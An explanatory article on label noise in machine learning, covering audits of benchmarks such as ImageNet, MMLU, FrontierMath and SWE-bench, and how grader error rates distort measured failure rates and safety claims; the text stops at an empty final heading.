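# Label noise and AI reliability: whether annotation errors undermine safety claims

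## Labels, annotation errors and safety claims

In machine learning, a label is the answer, category, preference or pass mark that a person or program attaches to an item of data and that developers then treat as correct. Developers use labelled data to train AI systems and then to test them. Some labels are wrong, meaning that they differ from the label a careful, competent person with enough information would have given. Researchers call a wrong label an annotation error, and they call such errors collectively label noise. The noise rate of a dataset is the share of its labels that are wrong.

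Annotation errors matter for safety because testers measure a system's failures indirectly, by counting how often its outputs disagree with the labels. A developer who says that a system rarely does harm is usually relying on such a count.

### What labels look like

The simplest kind of label is an image category. Someone looks at a photograph and types "dog", and from then on that word stands for what the photograph shows.

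The answer key used to score a model on an exam is a set of labels, and it works in much the same way. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models, covers 57 subjects from virology to professional law, and a model earns a point when it picks the option listed in the key. Students gathered the questions from freely available online sources (Gema, Leang and colleagues, *Are We Done with MMLU?*, 2024), so an answer could be wrong in the original source or copied incorrectly.

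A program can grade code written by a model. *SWE-bench* (2023) introduced a benchmark of 2,294 problems from real issues (mostly bug reports and feature requests) in 12 popular Python projects. The model receives the code and a description of the issue, and edits the code. A hidden set of software tests then runs. According to *Kozuchi Agent* (2026), the edit succeeds only if it passes the tests that expose the issue and keeps the existing tests passing. The pass or fail result is a label, even though no person has looked at the code. The grader is whatever decides whether an output passes, which can be a person, a set of software tests or another AI model.

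A label can also record a choice between two outputs. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), annotators rank two replies to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. In one example, reply A declines a request and explains the legal risks while reply B complies, so B should rank higher for helpfulness and A for harmlessness. The annotators also mark each reply as harmful or harmless. This is useful because the safer of two replies may still be unsafe, as *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) points out. For *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), more than 28 annotators worked with AI to sort replies into 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity.

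### Wrong labels, bad questions and honest disagreement

A test item can be faulty even if nobody mislabelled it. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) examined samples from fifteen benchmarks (standard test sets) in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, and their examples show the difference between wrong labels and other faults. One arithmetic problem states that there are 14 bags of cookies and then asks how many bags there are. The answer key lists 2, a wrong label that can be fixed by changing it to 14.

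Some questions are defective, and changing the answer key cannot fix them. One problem puts cows in ten stalls and a sentence later divides them among twenty. A geometry question asks about a curve whose equations are missing. Ambiguous questions make sense, but the evidence does not settle the answer. For example, a careful person asked whether a baby in a photograph has socks on might have to reply that the picture does not show it. Vendrow and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and removed the defective and ambiguous items.

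Gema and colleagues turned this kind of sorting into a fixed order of checks for MMLU. Their reviewers first asked whether the question and its options were clear, then whether exactly one option was right, and then whether that option matched the answer key. An econometrics question that refers to an "equation 16" missing from the text fails the first check. A question that fails only the last check has a wrong label in the strict sense. The order matters more for repairing a test than for the score, because any of these faults can make a model lose a point it deserved or gain one it didn't.

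Hidden software tests can reject good code or accept bad code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a 2026 audit of a harder successor to SWE-bench, describes both errors. Over-strict tests reject working code because they require details that the instructions never mentioned, while low-coverage tests check too little and accept incomplete code. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) had already found incorrect edits that passed the original benchmark's tests. Two rates measure these errors. The false alarm rate is the share of good outputs that the labels or the grader record as failures, and the miss rate is the share of real failures that they record as successes.

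Disagreement between annotators is harder to classify, because two competent people can give the same item different labels without either being wrong. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate such cases from mistakes. Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and decided, for each pair, whether the first sentence made the second true, made it false or left it open. They could give a pair more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged all the reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if none of the people who had given it still accepted their own reason.

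By that rule, 129 of the 878 distinct labels were errors. An average of 1.5 labels per pair remained, so much of the disagreement was not error. The pairs came from a collection chosen for earlier disagreement, so these proportions would not carry over to ordinary data. The error count also depends on the rule. One pair combined the statement that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents with the statement that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction and later withdrew the label, but two of the other three thought the reason given for it was sound. The label counts as an error because its author withdrew it, but it would be valid if a majority of the other annotators decided. Any reported noise rate depends on choices like this, whether or not they are stated.

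### Uniform, class-dependent and input-dependent noise

Two datasets with the same noise rate can be very different to work with, because their errors may be scattered or clustered. If 300 labels are wrong in a set of 3,000 photographs, 1,000 each of dogs, cats and fish, the noise rate is 10% wherever the errors fall.

Uniform noise gives every item the same chance of being mislabeled and picks the wrong label at random. About 100 of the dogs are then mislabeled, half as "cat" and half as "fish", and the same goes for the other animals. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, gives the general form. T(i, j) is the probability that an item of true class i carries the label j. With c classes and a noise rate τ, uniform noise means that T(i, i) = 1 − τ, and that T(i, j) = τ/(c − 1) for each wrong class j. In the example,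 τ is 0.1 and c is 3, so each wrong label has a probability of 0.05.

Class-dependent noise varies only with the true class. For example, people confuse dogs with cats more often than with fish. If 150 dogs are labeled "cat", 150 cats are labeled "dog" and every fish is labeled correctly, the noise rate is still 10%, but the errors don't matter to a user who cares only about fish.

Input-dependent noise varies with the item itself. Suppose that 500 of the photographs are dim and that half of those have wrong labels, compared with 2% of the 2,500 clear ones. The total is again 300 errors, with 250 among the dim photographs and 50 among the clear ones. The probability of a wrong label now depends on the photograph x as well as on its class, so no single table of T(i, j) can describe the noise. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) says that the two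 simpler models ignore the properties of individual examples and treat all members of a class alike.

Input-dependent noise is the most realistic of these models and probably the most worrying for safety, since hard and unusual cases are often the ones where a mistake does damage. It is also the least studied. Song and colleagues found that most existing methods assumed noise unrelated to the individual item, and *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) likewise counted far fewer experiments with artificial input-dependent noise. Reassuring results about label noise therefore need to be checked for which pattern of noise the experimenters used.

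### Errors in training data and errors in test data

In training, the label tells the model what to learn. For each example the developer computes a loss, a number that grows as the model's output departs from the label, and averages it over the whole dataset:

average loss = (1/N) × the sum, over all N examples, of loss(model's output, label)

Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, step by step, to lower this average. The formula uses the label, not the true answer, so if a dim photograph of a cat is labelled "dog", training pushes the model towards "dog" as strongly as if the label were correct. Whether this does lasting harm depends on how many other examples push the other way and how readily the model memorises exceptions.

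A wrong label in the test data does not change the model, but it does change the developer's view of how well the model performs. The model loses a point if it correctly recognises a mislabelled cat, and gains one if it makes the same mistake as the annotator.

Developers often take their training and test data from the same labelled collection, so both can contain the same labelling errors. If annotators consistently labelled cats in dim photos as "dog", the model learns the mistake and the test counts it as correct. The model can then score close to perfect while failing to recognise every dimly lit cat it meets in use. More test photos labelled the same way would not expose the fault, because they would contain the same error.

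Known label errors can also become an excuse for overlooking real model failures. Vendrow and colleagues say researchers tend to retire a benchmark once models score around 90 to 95%, assuming that bad labels account for the remaining errors. When they cleaned the benchmarks, they found that bad labels did account for much of the remainder, but models still made real mistakes. For example, most of the models they tested in early 2025 misinterpreted a sentence about someone who stirs coffee with a pen and finds that "it got full of ink", where "it" is the coffee.

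### From a labelled test to a decision to deploy

A safety claim here is a statement that a system fails in a harmful way no more often than a stated rate, under stated conditions. It usually forms part of a larger argument, such as the safety cases that engineers write in the nuclear, aviation and other hazardous industries. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) quote the established definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". For the most advanced AI, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) makes the numerical element explicit by requiring evidence that the likelihood of catastrophic outcomes is below an acceptable threshold.

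Several steps separate a label from such a claim, and errors can enter at more than one of them.

| Step | What the developer does | Where a wrong label can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Fits the model to labelled examples | The model learns a wrong answer or a harmful preference |
| Building the test | Collects test items and an answer key, or writes rules for a grader | The key is wrong, or the rules misdescribe what counts as harm |
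| Grading | Has a grader mark each output | The grader raises a false alarm or misses a failure |
| Measuring | Divides recorded failures by the number of outputs | No new label enters, but the earlier test errors carry through |
| Claiming | Compares the measured rate with a limit | The limit may be smaller than the error in the labels |
| Deciding | Releases the system, restricts it or holds it back | The decision inherits all of the above |

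If a system fails on 20 of 1,000 requests and the grader misses half of those failures while raising no false alarms, the developer measures a failure rate of 1% instead of the true 2%. The system would then appear to meet a limit of 1.5%.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the report that accompanied the model, gave results on clearly harmful requests in seven languages and 16 policy areas. The model's replies did not facilitate harm in 94.67% of cases when it was tested without added instructions, and in 99.53% with the instructions used on Anthropic's consumer site. Anthropic calls its grading "deliberately conservative". In one test, the model refused to name a drug dose but described how to make an injection safer, and many replies like this counted as failures even though they discouraged drug use. Competent people disagree about what counts as harm, and so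 about whether these replies were wrongly marked as failures. But a conservative grader errs mostly by overcounting failures, and readers can take that into account.

The stated conditions of a safety test matter as much as its error rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests built around conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average use. It also says that scores from older system cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because policies, graders and datasets change. A new grader can change a model's measured failure rate even if the model stays the same.

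Safety cases vary in how much they rely on labels. Feakins and colleagues argue that testing should be only one part of a safety case. Engineers trust an aircraft engine because of decisions made throughout its design, not merely because it passed its test flights. They also criticize safety cases for advanced AI for relying heavily, so far, on tests of the finished system. If they are right, annotation errors threaten AI safety cases more than they would threaten those of an older industry, which have more evidence besides tests.

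Developers sometimes argue that a system is safe because it lacks the ability to cause harm, which *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calls an "inability" argument. This argument relies on low scores in tests of skill, so an over-strict software test that rejects working code makes the model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is. Such false alarms are the dangerous kind of error here, whereas in a test of harmful replies they merely make a system look worse than it is.

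### Two questions about annotation error

Whether annotation errors make systems less safe is a separate question from whether they make claims about those systems' safety unfounded. The first is mainly about training data and the second mainly about test data and graders, and the answers can differ.

Badly labelled training data may well make a model worse, but a safety claim based on its measured failure rate will still be sound if the test labels are accurate. If the grader misses half of the harmful outputs, the claim is unfounded, even if the training labels are good. The grader's errors don't make the system more dangerous, but a developer who relies on the claim may use the system where it isn't safe. An unfounded claim can still be true if the real failure rate happens to be below the claimed limit. The usual way to check for labelling errors is a label audit, in which reviewers carefully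 relabel a sample of the data to estimate the noise rate. The audit can also show where the errors are concentrated.

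## How common annotation errors are and how they were measured

Researchers who work on label noise usually assume that it is everywhere. They reason that careful labelling is expensive, so people who build datasets often take their labels from paid crowds, web searches or programs, all of which produce errors. Audits have found wrong labels even in famous datasets, and the researchers infer that most datasets are probably worse, because most developers take less care than the makers of famous datasets did.

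Papers tend to give a figure for how common label errors are. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026), a statistics paper, puts the share of wrong labels in real-world datasets at roughly 5%. *AugLoss* (2022), which proposes a way to train image models on corrupted data, gives about 8% to 38.5% for public image datasets. The two figures don't overlap, which suggests they describe different things.

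A noise rate is hard to interpret without knowing who checked the labels, which items they checked and what they counted as an error. If an auditor checks only part of a dataset, the number of errors found is a minimum for the whole dataset. If that part is a random sample, its error rate is also an estimate of the overall rate. If the auditor checks only items that seem likely to be mislabeled, the error rate applies only to those items.

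### Ten test sets in 2021

The 5% figure comes from *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), in which Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller looked for wrong labels in ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. Until then, researchers had worried mostly about training labels and tended to treat test labels as correct.

Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so an algorithm chose which items people would check. A model predicted a label for each item without having trained on that item, and the algorithm flagged the items where the prediction and the given label disagreed most. Five workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, then reviewed each flagged item and chose the given label, the algorithm's suggestion, both or neither. An item counted as an error if fewer than three of the five chose the given label.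 For the two largest datasets, the workers reviewed only a random sample of the flagged items, and the researchers scaled up the result.

| Dataset | Contents | Items | Flagged items that workers confirmed as errors | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 10,000 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 10,000 | 20% | 0.54% |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 7,532 | 88% | 1.09% |
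| AudioSet | Sound clips | 20,371 | 90% | 1.35% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs | 29,780 | 19% | 1.54% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 25,000 | 55% | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 9,996,437 | 73% | 3.90% |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 50,000 | 54% | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 classes | 10,000 | 26% | 5.85% |
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 50,426,266 | 75% | 10.12% |

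Across the ten datasets, the workers confirmed an average of 51% of the flagged items, and the average error rate was 3.3%. That rate is a lower bound, because at this stage nobody had checked the items that the algorithm did not flag.

The average error rate also depends on how it is calculated. A plain mean gives the 10,000 digits in MNIST the same weight as the 50 million sketches in QuickDraw. If each item counts equally, the rate rises to about 9%, since QuickDraw holds more than four fifths of all the items. The median dataset has a rate of 2.2%. These figures describe ten public test sets that researchers used a lot, not real-world datasets in general.

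ImageNet's measured error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. Its test labels are not public, so the audit used the validation set, which researchers commonly use as a test set. The workers confirmed 2,916 errors there, or about 6% of the images. For 1,428 of these, a majority preferred the algorithm's label, as with a black stork labeled "white stork". For another 597, a majority said the image showed both things, such as a mantis and the fence behind it. For 293, a majority chose neither label, and for the remaining 598 there was no majority.

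Only about half of the 2,916 images had one clearly better label, which amounts to 2.9% of the validation set. The mantis photograph does show a mantis, so its label is incomplete rather than false, but a model that answers "fence" is still scored as wrong. ImageNet also has two classes called "crane" and two called "maillot", so an annotator could choose the right word and still be marked wrong.

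The researchers ran a second check to find out what the algorithm had missed. At least two experts reviewed each of 1,934 ImageNet images. The sample had one flagged and one unflagged image, chosen at random, from each class that had both. The experts agreed on 77% of the images and settled the rest together.

The experts judged that 16% of the unflagged images had label errors. The algorithm had left 89% of ImageNet unflagged, so this adds about 14 percentage points to the original 6, and Northcutt and colleagues concluded that the true rate was closer to 20%. This figure is an estimate from a random sample, so it is more informative about the whole set than the 6%. But most of the newly found errors were again in pictures of two things. The experts' results imply a rate of about 9% if we count only the images to which the given label did not apply at all.

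The estimate rose because the unflagged images were checked for the first time. The data don't support crediting the increase to the experts' skill. On the same flagged images, crowd workers spending 5 seconds per label found errors in 42.2% of cases, and experts spending 67 seconds found them in 41.4%. The experts more often decided that neither label on offer was right.

### Do the errors change which model looks best?

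Annotation errors in ImageNet as it stands mostly don't affect how models rank. When Northcutt and colleagues removed the errors they had found, the order of 34 published models hardly changed.

The results were very different on the mislabelled images alone. The researchers scored 34 models twice on the images that had a single corrected label. Against the original labels, NASNet, a large model, came first and ResNet-18, a much smaller one, came last. Against the corrected labels, ResNet-18 came first and NASNet came 29th.

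They then simulated noisier datasets by randomly deleting correctly labelled images, which increased the share of mislabelled images in the test set. When that share had risen from 2.9% to about 9%, ResNet-18 outperformed the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels. ResNet-50 still looked better on the original labels, so a developer who had only those would have picked the worse model. A similar reversal occurred in CIFAR-10 between a small and a large model of another family, after the mislabelled share rose by about 5 percentage points.

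Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large models learn the annotators' systematic mistakes, while small models lack the capacity to do so. They left testing this explanation to later work. For ImageNet, the flagging algorithm relied on predictions from a ResNet-50, so the mislabelled set consists of images on which a ResNet-50 tended to disagree with the original label. This may skew the result in favour of models that behave like a ResNet-50. The experiment does show that test errors can reverse a ranking, but it is less clear how often they do so in practice.

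### Where the range of 8% to 38.5% comes from

Song and colleagues write in the introduction to their survey that the reported share of corrupted labels in "real-world datasets" ranges from 8% to 38.5%. A table later in the survey lists the datasets behind this range. ANIMAL-10N, a set of animal pictures in ten classes, has 8% of its labels wrong, Food-101N has 18.4%, WebVision has 20%, and Clothing1M has 38.5%.

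The makers of these datasets gathered the labels cheaply, and researchers use the datasets to study the effects of cheap labels. *CleanNet* (2017), which introduced Food-101N, describes collecting 310,000 food pictures from Google, Bing, Yelp and TripAdvisor, and estimates that about 80% of the labels are right. The same paper describes Clothing1M as a dataset designed for learning from noisy data. Clothing1M holds a million pictures in 14 classes of clothing, and its labels have an estimated accuracy of 61.54%, which gives the 38.5% error rate at the top of the range.

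The numbers may be accurate for those four datasets, but they are misleading as a range for public image datasets because the sample is skewed toward noisy ones. The range also doesn't cover all the noisy datasets in the survey's own table. One version of CIFAR-10N, in which human annotators supplied the noise, has 40.2% wrong labels.

The table also understates some noise rates. It lists seven "clean" datasets, including ImageNet and CIFAR-100, with a noise rate of about 0%, but Northcutt and colleagues found at least 5.8% errors in each of those two. Researchers treat these datasets as clean because they want a correct starting point to which they can add artificial errors. As a result, reputable papers give noise rates for ImageNet of roughly 0%, 6% and 20%.

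Repeating the range affects how experiments are designed. *AugLoss* cites it to justify corrupting between 10% and 40% of the labels in otherwise clean datasets. A method that works with 40% noise may be useful, but few of the test sets in the 2021 audit had error rates close to that.

### Exam questions and the FrontierMath audit

Fewer people can judge the answer to a virology question than can recognize a stork in a photograph, so audits of exams need a different standard of proof from audits of image labels. Gema and colleagues built MMLU-Redux by manually reviewing a subset of the MMLU exam and recording the type of each error. They confirmed errors against the question's original source wherever one was available. This is a stronger check than a vote among crowd workers, though the source itself could be wrong.

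They called the share of errors non-negligible and did not replace MMLU's answers with their own. They also tried to correct the benchmark automatically and found it hard, even with the error types as a guide.

Answers to original research problems can't be checked against a published source. FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, is the clearest example of how this can lead to errors. Its problems come in four tiers of difficulty, and a specialist typically needs hours or days to solve one. A model submits a short program, and a script checks whether the program returns the stored answer.

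*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reports that more than 60 mathematicians contributed to the benchmark and that experts reviewed each problem for correctness and ambiguity. Second reviewers then checked a random subsample and found errors in about 1 problem in 20. The announcement compared this with the error rates of other major benchmarks such as ImageNet.

The estimate changed slightly over the following year. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* gave the original figure as 7%, counting fatal ambiguities in the questions as well as faults in the answer key or the checking script. At that time, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems.

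In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags looked valid. After people checked the flags, Epoch AI released a second version of the benchmark on 12 June and put the share of faulty problems at 42%.

The changelog on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) page gives the counts behind the 42% figure. Reviewers corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4, the hardest. That makes 147 faulty problems out of the original 350, of which 338 remain after the removals. This count covers the whole benchmark, so it is more informative than any of the earlier figures, although reviewers may still have missed some errors.

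Chance in drawing the subsample can hardly explain a jump from 5% to 42%. The benchmark grew after the first estimate, and the two groups of reviewers may not have counted exactly the same things, but the most likely explanation is that the first reviewers missed most of the errors. If the true rate was already near 42%, they caught about one in eight. A random sample protects an auditor against picking unusual items but not against missing errors, which is the bigger danger with problems this hard.

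#### Scores before and after

On the old version of FrontierMath, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists Tiers 1–3 scores of 51.7% for GPT-5.5 and 52.4% for GPT-5.5 Pro. On the corrected version, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores are higher on the new version and that the models rank in a similar order.

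The rise from about 52% to 87% has two causes, because Fable 5 was a stronger model and was also graded against a corrected answer key. Comparing GPT-5.5's scores is rougher but fairer, because the model stays the same. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on the corrected Tier 4. It had scored 51.7% on the uncorrected Tiers 1–3, which are supposed to be easier. The test settings may have differed, but scoring about 23 points higher on the harder tier suggests that the corrections alone raised scores substantially.

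In the old Tiers 1–3, 128 of 300 problems were faulty, so a model that solved every sound problem and failed every faulty one would have scored 57%. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 52.4%, more than nine tenths of that. The real maximum score was probably somewhat higher, since a model can sometimes pass a faulty problem, for instance by reading an ambiguous question as its author meant it.

The errors had already distorted the conclusions of a careful analysis. In the October 2025 article, Epoch AI pooled 127 runs of various models and found that at least one run had solved 165 of 290 problems, or 57%. Additional runs solved fewer and fewer new problems. Epoch AI also gave GPT-5 another 100 tries at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and it solved none of them. Epoch AI estimated that the models of the time would solve at most 70% of the problems however often they ran, allowed a cautious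 10% for errors, and concluded that some 20% were probably beyond the models' abilities.

A problem with a wrong answer in the key looks just like one that is too hard, because the model fails both every time. The article's method was sensible, and its 10% allowance for errors was larger than any estimate then available. But the noise rate was 42%, so errors alone could account for every problem that the article judged too hard for the model.

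The same fault in a test of hacking or biological skill would undermine any "inability" argument that relied on the score.

### Two audits of coding tests

An audit of a coding benchmark has to check whether the benchmark's hidden tests accept the right programs. OpenAI did two such audits in 2026.

The first concerned SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up subset of the original SWE-bench. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three experts on each, and keeping 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) returned to those 500 after the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tests explained the slow progress.

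The auditors examined only 138 of the 500 tasks, the ones that o3, an OpenAI model, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they raised. The auditors found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

The 59.4% rate among these 138 tasks can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because good models keep failing tasks with unfair tests, which makes those tasks more likely to be in this group. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, so even if the other 362 tasks were perfect, at least about 16% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified were faulty, although three experts had approved each one.

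Nearly all the faults made the tests reject correct solutions. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the instructions didn't specify. One task asked for a change to a program that draws diagrams of code, and its tests tried to import a function called "get_annotation". That name wasn't in the instructions, so a working solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had requested. One task described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. Models often fixed the bug described but failed the tests for the other two.

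OpenAI called these "narrow" and "wide" tests. A wide test demands too much, although its name sounds lenient. The remaining 5.1% of the audited tasks had various other problems.

Models sometimes passed such tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One task's tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the instructions did not ask for. The model's written reasoning included information about the parameter from the software's release notes. A faulty test can therefore reward a model for having seen the answer during training, so the score reflects memory more than skill. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, instead.

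#### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI later audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. An automated filter first read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks to be broken (27.4% of the public tasks). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%).

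OpenAI settled on an estimate that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Both counts, 27.4% and 34.1%, are closer to lower bounds, because the 445 tasks that passed the filter never got the deeper review. Both groups examined the same 286 tasks, so the gap between the counts reflects differences between the reviewers. The engineers were more willing to call a task broken and more often saw several faults in it.

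The two reviews differed most over tests that pass incomplete work. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks (about 69), and the agents in 4.1% (about 30). The SWE-bench Verified audit could hardly have found such tests, because it started from tasks that a model kept failing, and models easily pass lax tests. An audit that starts from failures will mostly find tests that reject correct work. A developer checking a benchmark on which its own models score badly also has more reason to look for unfair failures than for undeserved passes.

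The scores on SWE-Bench Pro suggest that undeserved or lucky passes were common. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. At 80.3%, the top model solved about 587 tasks, but the agents counted only 531 sound tasks and the engineers only 482. So the model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the agents' count, or 105 by the engineers'. Lax tests can explain some of these passes. In the others, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered it from training.

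The benchmark score is hard to correct with simple arithmetic because overly strict tests lower it, while lax tests and memorised answers raise it, and nobody can tell from the total which effect is larger. Knowing that 30% of the tasks are broken is a good reason to distrust the score, but it doesn't tell us whether the models are better or worse than they look.

### What the audits support

The claim that annotation errors are widespread is well supported, since auditors found some in every dataset described above, including ones that experts had already reviewed. But error rates range from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 42% for research-level mathematics, so the claim is little help in deciding whether to trust a particular test. In the 2021 audit, rates were lower for simple tasks and carefully curated datasets than for datasets collected automatically. FrontierMath was carefully curated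 but still had a very high rate, presumably because its problems were so difficult to check.

Estimates also tend to rise when better-equipped auditors recheck a dataset, most clearly where checking takes expertise, as with FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified. For everyday photographs, extra skill and time made almost no difference to the number of errors found. Part of any rise may come from counting more generously. Six reviewers will raise more objections than three, and a definition that includes ambiguous questions gives a higher rate than one limited to wrong answers. Even so, a low published rate for a hard test deserves suspicion until someone capable of solving the problems has tried to solve them. AI models increasingly do part of this work, and OpenAI expects them to find faults that were previously impractical for people to look for, so estimated noise rates for existing benchmarks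 may well rise again.

These findings are harder to apply to unaudited datasets, because the audited ones are not a random sample. Public benchmarks get more care and scrutiny than the private data most developers use, so Northcutt and colleagues expected private data to be noisier. But researchers often audit a benchmark because something about it already looks wrong, as OpenAI did when scores stalled, which could make audited benchmarks noisier than average. The fifteen benchmarks that Vendrow and colleagues chose to clean were also well known. Nobody has audited a random sample of datasets to a single standard, so there is no sound basis for calling 5%, or any other figure, the typical noise rate.

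The audits also leave out much of the data that matters most for safety, such as labels that record whether a reply is harmful or which of two replies is better. They cover photographs, reviews, exam questions, mathematics and code, where a careful judge can usually establish the right answer.

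## How wrong test labels change a measured failure rate

The gap between a test's measured failure rate and the true one depends on how many labels are wrong, whether those errors hide real failures or add false ones, and how often the system really fails. Knowing only that 5% of the labels are wrong is therefore not enough to work out the gap. When real failures are rare, a few wrong labels can easily outnumber them.

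### From the true failure rate to the recorded one

Suppose that a system really fails on a share f of its outputs, and that the grader has a false alarm rate A and a miss rate B. Some of the recorded failures are real, because the grader catches a share 1 − B of the true ones. The rest are good outputs that the grader wrongly failed. Good outputs make up a share 1 − f of the total, and the grader fails a share A of them. Adding the two gives the recorded failure rate q:

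q = (1 − B)f + A(1 − f)

For example, let f be 0.1%, A 1% and B 10%. Of 100,000 outputs, 100 are real failures, and the grader catches 90 of them. It also records 999 of the 99,900 good outputs as failures. That makes 1,089 recorded failures, so q is about 1.09%, almost eleven times the true rate. Only 90 of the 1,089, or about 8%, are real. Medical statisticians call this share the positive predictive value. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the general formula, which is (1 − B)f / q in these symbols.

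If a system fails on 1 in 1,000 outputs and a grader labels 99% of both good outputs and failures correctly, the grader will record about ten false failures for every real one. Even a system that never failed would have a recorded failure rate of about 1%, so its developer could not use the raw count to show that the true rate is under a limit of 0.5%.

Misses lower the recorded failure rate, and their effect grows as failures become more common. If the system fails on 20% of its outputs, the same grader records 18.8%. The two kinds of error cancel when the true failure rate f equals A/(A + B), which is about 9% here. The grader overstates true failure rates below that level and understates those above it.

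### Correcting the recorded rate

A developer who knows A and B can solve the equation for f:

f = (q − A) / (1 − A − B)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. In the example above, it recovers the true rate exactly, since (1.089% − 1%) / 0.89 = 0.1%.

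In practice the developer has only estimates of A and B, and the correction is very sensitive to A when A is close to q. If the developer estimates A at 0.9%, the corrected failure rate is 0.21%, more than twice the true value. If the developer estimates it at 1.1%, the corrected rate is slightly below zero. Errors in B change the result much less. A developer who estimated B at 20% would still get 0.11%.

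*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) works through a medical case with the same problem. In a study in East Africa, 225 pregnant participants took a rapid HIV test and 12 of them (5.3%) tested positive. An earlier study had compared the rapid test with a more accurate one. The rapid test missed 13 of 221 infections (B was about 5.9%) and gave a false positive for 1 of 32 uninfected people (A was about 3.1%). The corrected rate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a true rate of almost zero.

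About four fifths of the variance in that estimate comes from estimating A with only 32 uninfected people. The corrected rate would have been 5.7% if none of the 32 had tested positive, and negative if two had.

Some researchers replace a negative estimate with zero, as *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* does for antibody surveys. In a safety report, readers could mistake that zero for evidence that the system never fails, when the measurement was too crude to establish that. Edwards and colleagues suggest a better response, which is to treat an impossible estimate as a sign that the assumed error rates may be wrong or may come from a population unlike the one under study.

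The correction also becomes unreliable when A and B add up to nearly 1, because it divides by 1 − A − B, and dividing by a small number magnifies any mistake in the estimated error rates. The grader then fails good and bad outputs about equally often, so its verdicts carry almost no information. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, uses this denominator as a measure of a grader's quality, with 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one.

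Fiedler's main concern is that developers comparing two models may measure the grader's error rates on one model's answers and reuse them for the other to reduce labelling. In one simulation, one model was 5 percentage points better, and the grader's quality was 0.3 on one model's answers and 0.6 on the other's. Correcting both models' results with the same error rates gave a worse estimate of the gap than using the uncorrected grades.

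The same weakness appeared in real data. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, one grader's quality was 0.18 for answers from the model Gemma 3 and 0.53 for answers from Qwen 2.5. In that subject, a shared correction ranked the worse model higher, and the confidence interval for the difference between the models was entirely on the wrong side of zero. A developer who wants to correct a system's failure rate therefore has to measure the grader's errors on that system, using enough good outputs to estimate A precisely.

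### How much a wrong answer key can hide

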